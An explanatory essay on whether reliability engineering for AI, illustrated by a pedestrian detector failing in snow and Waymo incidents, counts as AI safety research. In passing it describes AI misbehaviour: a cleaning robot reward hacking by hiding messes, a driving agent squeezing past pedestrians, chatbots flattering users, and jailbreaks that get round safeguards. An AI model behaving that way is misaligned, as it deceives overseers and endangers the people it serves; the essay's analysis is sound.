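# Whether reliability engineering for deployed AI systems counts as AI safety research

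## Distribution shift, reliability and safety

Reliability engineering is the practice of predicting, measuring and reducing the failures of systems in use. Engineers developed it for machinery and now apply it to products with machine-learned parts, such as driving systems and diagnostic software. AI safety research is younger and less clearly defined. Some of it deals with accidents involving systems already on sale, and some with the possibility that much more capable systems could escape human control. Researchers disagree about whether reliability engineering for AI counts as AI safety research.

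Suppose a company's cars detect pedestrians with a camera and a neural network trained mostly on pictures of clear weather. The company now wants to sell the cars in a city with long winters, so a team of engineers spends a year getting the network to work in snow. This could count as AI safety research because a car could kill a pedestrian the network misses. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) also includes safe behaviour on unfamiliar inputs among its five research problems. But the company would need the network to work in snow even if nobody had ever worried about AI, and none of the team's work addresses what a more capable system might try to do.

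### Distribution shift

A machine-learning system learns patterns from examples, and its developers usually assume that later inputs will come from the same source. The training distribution, p₀, describes how often different inputs and their correct answers appear in the training data, and p∗ is the distribution the system meets in deployment. Distribution shift is any difference between the two. The notation comes from Amodei and colleagues, who call this "distributional shift". They wanted a system under shift to often perform well on p∗ and to detect when it is performing badly. They had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very poorly on noisy ones while reporting high confidence in their wrong answers. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) notes that a pedestrian missed by a car's system "leaves no trace at run time".

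Covariate shift is the special case in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input does not. If x is the image and y the right answer (pedestrian or no pedestrian), then p₀(x) differs from p∗(x) while p₀(y|x) equals p∗(y|x). Snow looks like a good example, since a person in snow is still a person. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review for safety engineers, gives the similar example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A fault in the vehicle can also shift the inputs, for example when its camera starts to blur images.

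To illustrate how much a shift can matter, suppose the detector is wrong on 1% of clear images and 20% of snowy ones.

| | Clear | Snow | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1% | 20% | |
| Share of training data | 90% | 10% | 2.9% |
| Share of deployment | 40% | 60% | 12.4% |
| Importance weight | 0.44 | 6 | |

On the training mix, the error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. In the new city, it is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.4%. The detector is unchanged and is no more likely to err on any given picture.

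The team could have predicted the rise without labelling a single picture from the new city. The method is importance weighting: count each training example in proportion to p∗(x)/p₀(x), how much more common that kind of input is in deployment than in training. For clear images the weight is 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, and for snowy ones 0.6/0.1, or 6. Now take 1,000 labelled images which follow the training mix but which the team kept out of training. The 900 clear ones produce 9 errors and the 100 snowy ones 20. A plain count gives 29 errors in 1,000. The weighted count gives 9 × 0.44 + 20 × 6 = 124, which is the 12.4% that the cars will meet. The arithmetic works because p₀ cancels:

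Σ p₀(x) × (p∗(x)/p₀(x)) × error(x) = Σ p∗(x) × error(x)

The team can also retrain with the same weights, so that a mistake on a snowy picture adds more to the network's training loss than a mistake on a clear one.

All this rests on the covariate-shift assumption, which Amodei and colleagues call very strong and untestable. Testing it would require correct answers from deployment, which the team lacks. The assumption is not obviously true even here, because many pictures are ambiguous. A dim upright shape under snow might usually be a person in the streets where the company collected its data but usually a bollard in the new city, so the best answer would change even though the image is the same. The weights don't account for this change, so the prediction can be wrong without warning.

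A more mundane problem is variance. Suppose that only 1% of the training data had been snowy. The weight for snow is then 60, and a test set of 1,000 images contains about ten snowy ones, on which the detector makes two errors on average. Each error moves the estimate by six percentage points. About one time in nine, the ten images will contain no errors, and the team will predict an error rate of 0.4% when the true rate is 12.4%. *Concrete Problems* warns that the variance can even be infinite when p₀ and p∗ are far apart. A common remedy is to raise the weights to a power below one (a power of one half turns 60 into about 8), which reduces the variance by correcting only part of the shift. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) points out that the best power depends on things the analyst does not know, including how severe the shift is.

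If snow never appeared in training, the method fails without any warning. The weight for snow would be 0.6 divided by zero, but there are no snow images in the training set to apply it to, so the calculation uses only the clear images, at a weight of 0.4, and returns 0.4%. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that whenever deployment includes inputs that had no chance of appearing in training, the weighted figure is lower than the true one, for every classifier and every loss function that is always positive. Their repair needs a small labelled sample from deployment, which in this example would have to include images of snow. It separates the inputs that resemble the training data from those that do not, applies weights based on the first group, and adds the second group directly to the training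 set.

The jump from 1% to 20% in the invented example probably exaggerates the effect of snow on pedestrian detection, and darkness would have been a more realistic choice. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime driving images and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. They measured performance with mAP50, a score between 0 and 1 that penalises both missed objects and false alarms. For pedestrians, the score fell by 1% to 11% in snow and by 35% to 49% at night. Snow had a much larger effect on bus detection, where the score fell by 45% to 66%. However, the clear and bad-weather images come from two separately collected datasets, so any difference in cameras or streets also affects these figures.

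A single error rate for snow, like the one in the table above, can hide differences between light and heavy snow. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, found that detectors using lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, became more accurate as the snow got heavier. Falling flakes added noise, but the objects to be detected also returned more laser points, which had a larger effect. They may have returned more points because settled snow enlarges a vehicle's surface and scatters light more evenly.

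### Reliability, robustness, safety and alignment

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function under stated conditions for a stated time or number of uses. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it similarly in its AI Risk Management Framework, as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. We wouldn't call the brakes unreliable, because no one designed them to stop a car in that distance. The detector's reliability is likewise defined only for particular conditions. If errors were independent, it would process about 34 images between errors on the training mix and about 8 in the snowy city. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because a snowstorm spoils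 thousands of frames in a row and so errors are not independent. A company that had promised no more than one error per 30 images in mostly clear weather would have met that promise even though its cars performed badly all winter.

Reliability engineers mainly collect data on failures and model when future ones will occur. If T is the time to failure, the reliability function R(t) is the probability that T exceeds t. From this function they derive the mean time to failure or, for repairable systems, the mean time between failures. Many products follow a "bathtub curve", with frequent early failures from flaws in design or manufacture, a long flat stretch of random failures, and a rise at the end as parts wear out. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, applies the curve to AI. Software does not physically wear out, so the post replaces wear with new data drifting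 away from what the system learned, which is a form of distribution shift. Reliability engineers or their close colleagues often do safety assurance as well. They work out how a component such as a pedestrian detector could contribute to an accident, set requirements for it accordingly, and assemble evidence that it meets them. The detailed methods differ considerably between cars and hospitals.

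Robustness is the degree to which performance holds up when conditions depart from those stated or trained for. One simple measure divides accuracy under the changed conditions by accuracy under the normal ones. For the invented detector, that is 80% divided by 99%, or about 0.81. Whether a failure counts against robustness or reliability depends on the specification. Once the company lists snow among the conditions in which its cars must work, a failure in snow counts against reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead treat robustness as one of four dimensions of reliability, alongside consistency, predictability and safety, where "safety" means only that failures have limited consequences. They took the scheme from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill.

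In engineering generally, safety means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and Leveson has long argued that it is distinct from reliability. Her example of a reliable but unsafe system is a chemical plant that runs without interruption while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. Safe but unreliable systems include those that engineers design to fail into a harmless state. One example would be a driverless shuttle that pulls over and stops whenever snow covers its camera. It might carry very few passengers in a snowy month, but it would not run anyone over.

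Reliability and safety can conflict. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, note that a navy could reduce accidents on its aircraft carriers by letting only the most experienced pilots land, and only in perfect weather, but the ships would then be of little use for training crews for combat. Pedestrian detectors involve a similar trade-off on a smaller scale. A detector reports an object when its confidence passes a threshold, and lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Taylor and colleagues found that with a threshold set on clear days to keep misses at or below 20%, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Lowering the threshold enough to bring misses back down to 20% came with 43 to 117 false alarms per image, so many that a car that braked for each one would be unusable.

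Safety is also a property of the whole system and its surroundings, so nobody can certify it by inspecting the parts one at a time. On Leveson's account, the Mars Polar Lander was lost even though its legs and software both behaved as designed. The legs produced a spurious signal when they unfolded during the descent, as engineers knew such legs do. The software interpreted the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. In a column for Communications of the ACM, she adds the case of guidance software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in Ariane 5. That software was not trained on data, but like a learned model under distribution shift, it was used in conditions for which nobody had prepared it. A better detector is therefore only part of the snow team's job. Whether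 anyone gets hurt also depends on what the car does with the detector's output, how long it needs to stop on ice and who else is on the road.

Alignment means making an AI system try to do what its designers or users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines its opposite, misalignment, as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Both definitions presuppose a system with something like aims, or at least with capabilities that it can direct one way or another. They are hard to apply to a pedestrian detector, which draws boxes around the people it finds in images and, when it misses someone in a snowstorm, has failed to find the person. A driving agent trained to keep journeys short, however, might recognise every pedestrian correctly and still squeeze past them at speed. Better vision would not fix that fault, and might even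 let the agent pass closer. The snow team's robustness work should make the cars safer, provided the company does not respond by letting them drive faster in winter, but it would not change an agent like this one.

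## From a core safety problem in 2016 to product reliability

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of a real-world AI system. A car hitting a pedestrian because its detector fails in snow is an example. Amodei and colleagues noted that public discussions often used "AI safety" to mean preventing such accidents. Much of the public discussion of AI accidents at the time concerned superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. They thought that these scenarios encouraged speculation and that studying practical problems in current machine learning was usually more productive.

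### The 2016 list

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts its five problems by where the design process goes wrong. A designer may write down the wrong objective. The objective may be right but impractical to check often, so the system extrapolates badly from the few checks it gets. Or the system may do harm despite having the right objective, because it learned from too little or badly chosen data, or because the model is too simple. The paper illustrates each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

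| Problem | What went wrong | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Wrong objective | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| Reward hacking | Wrong objective | Cover a mess with something it can't see through |
| Scalable oversight | Right objective, too expensive to check often | Throw out someone's phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| Safe exploration | Right objective, harmful experiments while learning | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
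| Distributional shift | Right objective, unfamiliar conditions | Clean an office with harsh materials that worked on factory floors |

A better objective would not fix the problem in the last row, because the robot is supposed to clean and would do so safely if it understood where it was. Similarly, a robot that had never seen a pet might try to wash one with soap.

Shift belonged on a list of safety problems mainly because systems can fail under it without anyone noticing. Amodei and colleagues imagined a medical classifier so confident in a wrong diagnosis that nobody flags the case for human inspection. A language model might produce offensive text while confident that it is fine. An agent running a power grid might wrongly conclude that a region is short of power and overload the grid while trying to help. The last example is the most serious, because the agent acts directly on the world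 and people may have no chance to correct it. Learned safety checks have the same weakness. If a car relies on its vision system to confirm that a route is clear, snow that hides a pedestrian can also cause the system to report a clear route.

Besides importance weighting, the authors reviewed other ways to get good performance on p∗ and a warning when performance is bad. One is to choose a family of models rich enough to include the true relationship between inputs and answers. A single model is then best under both p₀ and p∗, and the only remaining difficulty is having enough data to find it. In practice, the true relationship is often too complicated for the model family to include. Another approach is to drop the covariate-shift assumption and assume that something else stays fixed. For instance, pedestrians might be more common in the new city but look the same as before. Such assumptions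 are often easier to test, but methods built on them can perform very badly if the model is wrong.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also draws on econometrics, where analysts often specify only part of a model. In the regression y = w·x + v, an analyst can assume only that the noise v averages zero at every value of x. That is enough to identify w, and the same w still minimizes squared error if the mix of inputs changes.

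A related method, unsupervised risk estimation, aims only to find out how badly a model is doing. Suppose the snow team's cars carry a camera, a lidar and a radar, each with its own software for deciding whether a pedestrian is ahead. The team has no correct answers from the snowy streets, but it can count how often the three agree. Say the camera agrees with the lidar 74% of the time and with the radar 74% of the time, while the lidar and radar agree 82% of the time. Assume that the three make errors independently, that each is equally likely to be wrong whether or not a pedestrian is there, and that each does better than a coin toss. Two systems with accuracies a and b then agree at the rate

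A = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), so that 2A − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

The three agreement rates give values of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.64 for 2A − 1. Multiplying the two that involve the camera and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.48 / 0.64 = 0.36, which is the square of 2a − 1 for the camera. So 2a − 1 is 0.6, and the camera's accuracy is 80%. The team has found the 20% error rate without labelling an image, and the calculation would work even if the training data had contained no snow, a case in which importance weighting fails. However, if a blizzard hides a pedestrian from all three sensors, they agree on the wrong answer. Their errors are then no longer independent, and the estimated accuracy is too high.

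The last approach is to train on several distributions at once and hope that a model that handles all of them will also handle a new one. One author had found that this worked for speech recognition. The authors thought it especially important to stress-test such a model on conditions substantially different from any in its training data.

A system that detects a shift must still decide what to do next. It can ask a human, but it may be unclear what to ask, and in an emergency there may be no time. It can also fall back on a cautious policy, and designers can require that a safe state always remain within reach, as with a shuttle that never drives where it could not pull over. The authors knew of no work that had combined such fallbacks with methods for detecting shift. Agents also have options that classifiers lack. For example, a robot that can't make out speech in a noisy room could move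 closer to the speaker.

Much of this is close to reliability engineering. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" compared learned systems with conventional software, where a component can come with a contract that specifies what it will do under given conditions. The paper called the implicit contract of most machine-learning systems "extremely brittle", because it guarantees good performance only if training and deployment match exactly. It called for weaker conditions that would be easier to reason about. These correspond to the "stated conditions" in the definition of reliability.

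Even so, Amodei and colleagues listed engineers of safety-critical machines under "related efforts". They praised these engineers for formally verifying the US federal aircraft collision avoidance system, but observed that the field had done little work on modern machine learning. They said much the same about the "futurist community", the academics and non-profits worried about superintelligence, though their own list included problems from both communities.

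### Specification, robustness and alignment

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a paper from DeepMind (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), turned the distinction between bad objectives and other failures into a formal test. It introduced small simulated worlds in which a learning agent could misbehave in various ways. The agent can observe its reward, but not a second score that measures whether it behaved as its designers intended. If the two scores differ, the agent can earn reward by behaving badly, and the problem is one of specification. If they are the same, the agent has every incentive to behave well, and the problem is one of robustness. Robustness problems include distributional shift, safe exploration, adversaries and the risk that an agent damages itself through its own actions. Neither of the two learning algorithms tested, A2C and Rainbow, both recent at the time, solved the problems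 satisfactorily.

Distribution shift still counted as a safety problem under this test, since specification and robustness were both safety problems. In 2018 DeepMind's safety researchers added a third category, assurance, which covers the monitoring and control of systems in use. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits the gridworlds with agents built on language models and keeps the original division, with distribution shift under robustness. In its version, the agent learns in one layout and then has to cope with a changed one, for example with moving obstacles.

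Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, proposed a definition of alignment in 2018 that did more to separate the two groups of problems. He called an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes the operator prefers them to oranges is aligned but mistaken. Better information would make the assistant more useful without making it more aligned. By the same reasoning, a driving agent that does its best to avoid people but misses one in a snowstorm is aligned. Christiano doubted that the question of alignment was meaningful for systems with very low capabilities, which would exclude the pedestrian detector.

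Christiano preferred this narrow definition partly because broader ones included problems that seemed much less urgent and seemed likely to need different techniques. Rohin Shah, who later led the writing of Google DeepMind's safety plan, liked it for a similar reason. He argued that an AI that tries to do what people want could still make mistakes but seemed much less likely to cause human extinction. Wei Dai objected that some of the problems moved into "competence" were just as urgent. One of Dai's examples was a kind of distribution shift, in which a well-meaning AI changes people's lives so fast that their values stop giving sensible answers. Christiano partly agreed, regretted using a definition to suggest priorities, and did not think it obvious that alignment mattered more than other aspects of safety.

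So the definition was not meant as a judgment on robustness. But anyone who adopted it and also used "alignment" to mean "safety" would exclude robustness from both.

John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who both helped write the 2016 list, also helped write a successor, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). It kept robustness as one of four problems, alongside monitoring, alignment and "external safety", which covers risks in how people and organisations handle AI systems, such as cyberattacks. It puts the two demands of 2016 under separate headings, with performing well in unusual conditions under robustness and knowing when performance is bad under monitoring. Monitoring includes anomaly detection and calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, events to which it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time.

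Hendrycks and colleagues took their main example of the need for robustness from driving. A stop sign may be tilted, partly hidden or shown on an LED display. Drivers should ignore one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Each case is rare, but there are very many of them, and models trained on enormous amounts of driving data still failed on them. The researchers regarded this as "only a preview" of the difficulties AI systems would face in environments more complex than a road.

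Within robustness work, however, they gave priority to long-term and long-tail risks, and to problems that would get harder during the decade, whether because of greater capabilities or for other reasons. They also wanted benchmarks to favour "wild" shifts, which cause large drops in accuracy, over "mild" ones. In tests by Mahin and colleagues, darkness harmed pedestrian detection far more than snow did. By that standard, a team working on darkness would have a stronger claim to be doing safety research than one working on snow.

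### Language models and the category of mistakes

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022, and much safety research moved to language models. Distribution shift is harder to identify in them. The snow team can count the snowy images in its training data, but a language model has learned from a large share of the public internet, so it is often unclear whether a request is unlike anything in the training data. Many of the failures that attracted attention also had other explanations. A chatbot that flatters its users may have learned to do so because people rated flattering answers highly, which in the 2016 scheme is a problem with the objective, and one that gives instructions for a crime may have been tricked by a user.

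Laboratories also began to separate work on current products from work on future systems. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team for aligning AI much smarter than humans, in addition to its existing work on the safety of models such as ChatGPT. OpenAI used the word "safety" for both, and dividing staff this way doesn't by itself imply that only one group does safety research.

Google DeepMind published a more explicit division of the problems in April 2025. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out a plan for AI that performs at least as well as 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Victoria Krakovna, Tom Everitt and Shane Legg worked on both this plan and the gridworlds. The plan distinguishes four areas of risk:

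- **Misuse:** a user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- **Mistakes:** the AI causes harm without knowing that it will.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault.

The plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Its examples of mistakes come from two settings that were also used in 2016 to illustrate distribution shift. In one, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. In the other, a medical system makes a poor decision because staff shared something important by word of mouth and never entered it in the digital records. The failures differ slightly, since the 2016 systems misinterpret unfamiliar inputs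 and the 2025 systems lack information, but in both cases the mistake comes from a wrong or incomplete picture of the situation.

This scheme depends heavily on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues use very broadly. An AI counts as knowing the reason for a harmful output if that reason is present in the system or its training process, even if the AI could not state it. Lending software that rejects applicants because they belong to a minority is therefore misaligned, even if it has no plan to cause harm. By contrast, a chatbot that jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral has made a mistake.

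A detector that fails in snow is harder to classify. If nothing inside the network distinguishes the images in which it misses someone, the failure looks like a mistake. But if engineers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activations, to pick out those images, then the information would be present in the system, and that is close to the paper's test for misalignment. The paper says that its four areas overlap and are not meant as a complete classification. A borderline case is therefore not a serious objection, but it does suggest that "the AI didn't know" is a less definite criterion than it first appears.

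Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of the plan for several reasons. They consider only harm severe enough to significantly damage humanity, and few single mistakes could do that. Mistakes also involve no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should work about as well against an AI's errors as against a person's. Where adversaries are a concern, defences strong enough to stop them should stop accidents too. Finally, mistakes come from a lack of capability or information, and many people are already working to make AI more capable.

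They allow two exceptions. The first is original research, where an AI might invent something catastrophic without recognising the danger. Their example is "mirror life", which an AI might have developed if scientists had not already warned of its risks. The second is military use, where competition could push states to deploy AI despite extreme stakes. For cases that need greater assurance, the authors recommend keeping AI out of the most dangerous settings, such as the decision to use nuclear weapons, or having a separate system check each action before it takes effect, as Google did when it used AI to cool data centres. They also recommend starting with low-stakes uses and raising the stakes only after engineers have fixed the problems they find, as developers of self-driving cars already do.

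The argument from severity is sound but limited. A detector that misses pedestrians in snow might kill many people over several winters, but it would not endanger humanity. The authors concede, though, that safety engineering's good record against severe harm partly reflects their high threshold for what counts as severe. That record is weaker evidence about whether the same methods keep ordinary accidents rare when the component that fails is a neural network.

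They disagree on this point with Hendrycks and colleagues, who thought it unwise to rely only on established engineering practice. A neural network has no separate modules that engineers can inspect one at a time, so the cause of an error is hard to locate and a short patch rarely fixes it. DeepMind's authors expect mistakes to become rarer as AI becomes more capable, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues thought rare events might become harder to handle, because future systems would work in broader and more connected environments. Both could be right if AI makes fewer errors on any given task while people give it more difficult and consequential ones.

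"Robust training" is one of the plan's main defences against misalignment, and better estimates of a model's uncertainty are meant to strengthen the others. Another of its concerns is goal misgeneralisation, in which a competent system pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. Its advice on mistakes even refers engineers to the same robustness techniques. But it sets aside the harm that a well-intentioned system does through ignorance, which includes most of the examples that Amodei and colleagues gave under distributional shift.

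### Reliability in the 2026 international reports

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped to produce, by contrast puts such failures, some of them ordinary product failures, in the same category of risk as loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction. Its chapter on risks from malfunctions has about five pages on "reliability challenges" and about eight on "loss of control". The reliability section covers fabricated information, faulty computer code and misleading medical advice, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. No combination of current methods eliminates these failures, and AI agents may make them more dangerous by leaving people less time to intervene. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists the possible results as physical or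 psychological harm and, for users, also damaged reputations, legal liability and financial loss.

The report's 2026 edition narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It no longer covered bias, privacy, copyright or environmental damage, as the previous edition had, but it kept reliability. The report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A chatbot that gives a patient bad medical advice is therefore within its scope, while a program that only looks for tumours in scans is not, even if it makes the same error about the same patient.

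*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) draws the same boundary and gives an example of what it excludes: "Narrow systems such as self-driving cars are therefore out of scope." The document came out of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries. One of its four main chapters, on building "trustworthy, secure and reliable" systems, follows what the authors call a classic safety engineering framework, in which developers specify how a system should behave, check that this is what people need, build the system and verify that it meets the specification. The authors also describe doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents as a leading obstacle to their adoption. They think progress would encourage innovation as well as reduce harm, so they see no conflict in a problem being both commercially important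 and a safety problem.

Their account of alignment also weakens the distinction Christiano drew. They observe that scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals, if any, current AI systems have. In practice, they say, much safety research uses "alignment" to mean that an AI behaves as intended. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian is not behaving as intended, whatever its goals. By that definition, the snow team's work would count as alignment research if its product were not a car.

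In these documents, robustness has increasingly come to mean resistance to deliberate attacks. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed attacks on AI systems as a related problem, outside their main five. A year later, Leike and colleagues grouped adversaries with distributional shift, and in 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues gave attacks one of their two sections on robustness. Casper and Mindermann still define a robust system as one that copes with both unfamiliar and hostile inputs. But the part of their chapter with robustness in its title is about adversarial attacks, and much of their discussion of robustness testing is about "jailbreaks", the tricks users use to get round a model's safeguards. They give much less attention to unusual situations that nobody has deliberately created.

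To show how systems can fail when they meet other AI systems, Casper and Mindermann describe a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers but may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which behave differently. This is distribution shift in almost exactly the 2016 sense. Elsewhere they say such cars worry them less because even a highly autonomous car that drove better than any human could do nothing else, so it would pose a negligible risk of loss of control.

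Research on loss of control has meanwhile taken up methods from the 2016 paper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists more varied training environments and monitoring for anomalies among the promising ways to address the causes of misalignment. The first resembles the 2016 proposal to train on several distributions, and the second is a way to notice when a system faces conditions unlike those it was trained on.

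### Who reclassified the problem

The reclassification is clearest among researchers whose main concern is severe harm from very capable AI. DeepMind's plan is good evidence of it because the authors give their reasons and several of them had helped to define the earlier categories. However, the plan gives only one laboratory's position. The authors also say that other risks matter and recommend safety engineering to deal with them, so leaving a problem to other people need not mean that a laboratory thinks it has nothing to do with safety.

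Writers with a broader idea of AI safety never stopped treating reliability as a safety problem. Hendrycks and colleagues used driving as a leading example five years after the original list, and the two international reports of 2026 still count unreliable AI as a safety risk. The reports exclude the snow team because it is building a detector rather than a general-purpose model. If the company replaced the detector with a model that could also answer questions and operate a robot, the team might fall within the reports' scope while working on the same snowy streets.

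Engineers of safety-critical systems had no reason to reclassify anything, because a missed pedestrian had always been a safety problem in their sense of the word. In a 2025 review of methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, Hodge and colleagues described the purpose of those methods as "safety assurance".

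## How engineers handle distribution shift in driving and medical imaging

Several companies already face distribution shift on public roads, and hospitals face a version of it whenever they buy software trained on another hospital's patients. Driving problems are better documented because US regulators publish much of what goes wrong. Most of that record concerns Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, whose robotaxis carry passengers without a driver.

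### Limiting where the car drives

Engineers start by defining the car's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which an automated system should work. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has to approve it. A Waymo filing to the state's utilities commission attaches the statement and map that the DMV approved in November 2025. The domain supplies the "stated conditions" in the definition of reliability. It also lets engineers reduce distribution shift without changing the network, by narrowing p∗ until it looks more like p₀.

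In the invented snowy city, keeping the cars parked whenever it snows would cut the detector's error rate from 12.4% to 1%, but would eliminate 60% of the driving. It would also require a way to detect snow. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of snowy images and no clear ones. Out of 1,000 images, the car would act on 400 clear ones, with 4 errors, and on the 30 snowy ones the monitor missed, with 6 errors if they are as hard as the other snowy images. The error rate would be 10 in 430, or 2.3%, with most of the errors coming from the missed snowy images.

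In spring 2026, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its robotaxis could drive. On 20 April, an empty robotaxi came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, according to the recall report Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The software could detect possible flooding and slow the car, but might not stop it. While engineers worked on a permanent fix, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. Every affected car had those changes by the end of the same day, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall (2026).

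### Collecting and simulating rare scenes

Even in the conditions a self-driving car is designed for, engineers need examples of situations it rarely meets, and they usually collect them from their fleet. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) describes how Tesla collects data from cars it has sold, trains new models on it and sends the updates back, while Uber hired test drivers to log thousands of miles. Both methods expose other road users to an unfinished system. Collecting data to solve distributional shift can therefore cause unsafe exploration, which is also among the problems listed in the original 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

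Simulation avoids that risk. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025) surveys ways to find and generate "corner cases", the rare scenes most likely to confuse a car. Engineers can also make dangerous events more common in a simulator than on the road, then correct the crash estimate afterwards. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles on the road but once every 10 miles in the simulator. In 1,000 simulated miles there are 100 cut-ins, and five end in a crash. Each counts as a thousandth of a crash, because cut-ins were 1,000 times too frequent, so the estimate is 5 crashes per million miles. That thousandth is the importance weight p∗(x)/p₀(x) again, with p₀ now describing the simulator instead of the training data.

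*TeraSim* (2025) presents a simulator that fills the road with naturally behaving traffic instead of running through prepared scenes. In about 6,000 test runs, the planning module of the driving software Autoware Universe crashed about once every 240 miles, some 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The simulator gave the planner the exact position of every object and the colour of every traffic light, so none of these crashes could have come from a failure to detect something, such as a pedestrian hidden by snow. The complete car, with imperfect vision, might do worse.

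### Monitoring the inputs and stopping safely

A monitor in a moving car has to detect distribution shift without correct labels to check the network's predictions against. One common design stores a summary of the network's internal activations on the training images and measures how far the activations for each new image are from that summary. Another runs several networks on the same image and checks whether they disagree. Both designs require engineers to choose a threshold for raising an alarm. If a camera takes ten pictures a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per picture means a false alarm every ten seconds on average, so it makes sense for the system to respond only when a warning persists over many frames.

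The car can then slow down, ask a person for help or stop. Waymo's cars are Level 4 on the standard scale of driving automation, so in the conditions they are designed for, they must be able to reach a safe stop without a human taking over.

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests came in so fast that a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to worsen the traffic jams. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos had crowded the junction outside his flat and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told the fleet to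 pull over.

A cautious rule can work on ordinary days but fail when many cars request help at once. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. Normally 10 requests arrive each minute, and cars get an answer almost at once. If a power cut raises this to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and a car that joins it after half an hour will wait 15 minutes.

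Waymo had designed for dark signals, and its procedure had worked in smaller outages. This time, many cars met dark signals at once, a condition that tests of one car at a time would not have revealed. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, as Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so a fallback that relies on remote workers can fail when cars most need it. A stopped car is usually safe for its passengers but may endanger people waiting for an ambulance, and Axios raised the prospect of hundreds of robotaxis freezing in an earthquake, flood or fire.

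Waymo responded by giving the cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This presumably shortens the queue by removing some human checks, so it is an improvement only if the cars were nearly always right when they requested one.

### Incident reports and recalls

Companies that run automated cars in the United States must report certain crashes to NHTSA under a standing order from 2021. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told the regulator the same day and filed its formal report five days later, according to NHTSA's *Investigation PE26001* (2026). A company that finds a safety defect must also file a recall, even if the remedy is an over-the-air software update.

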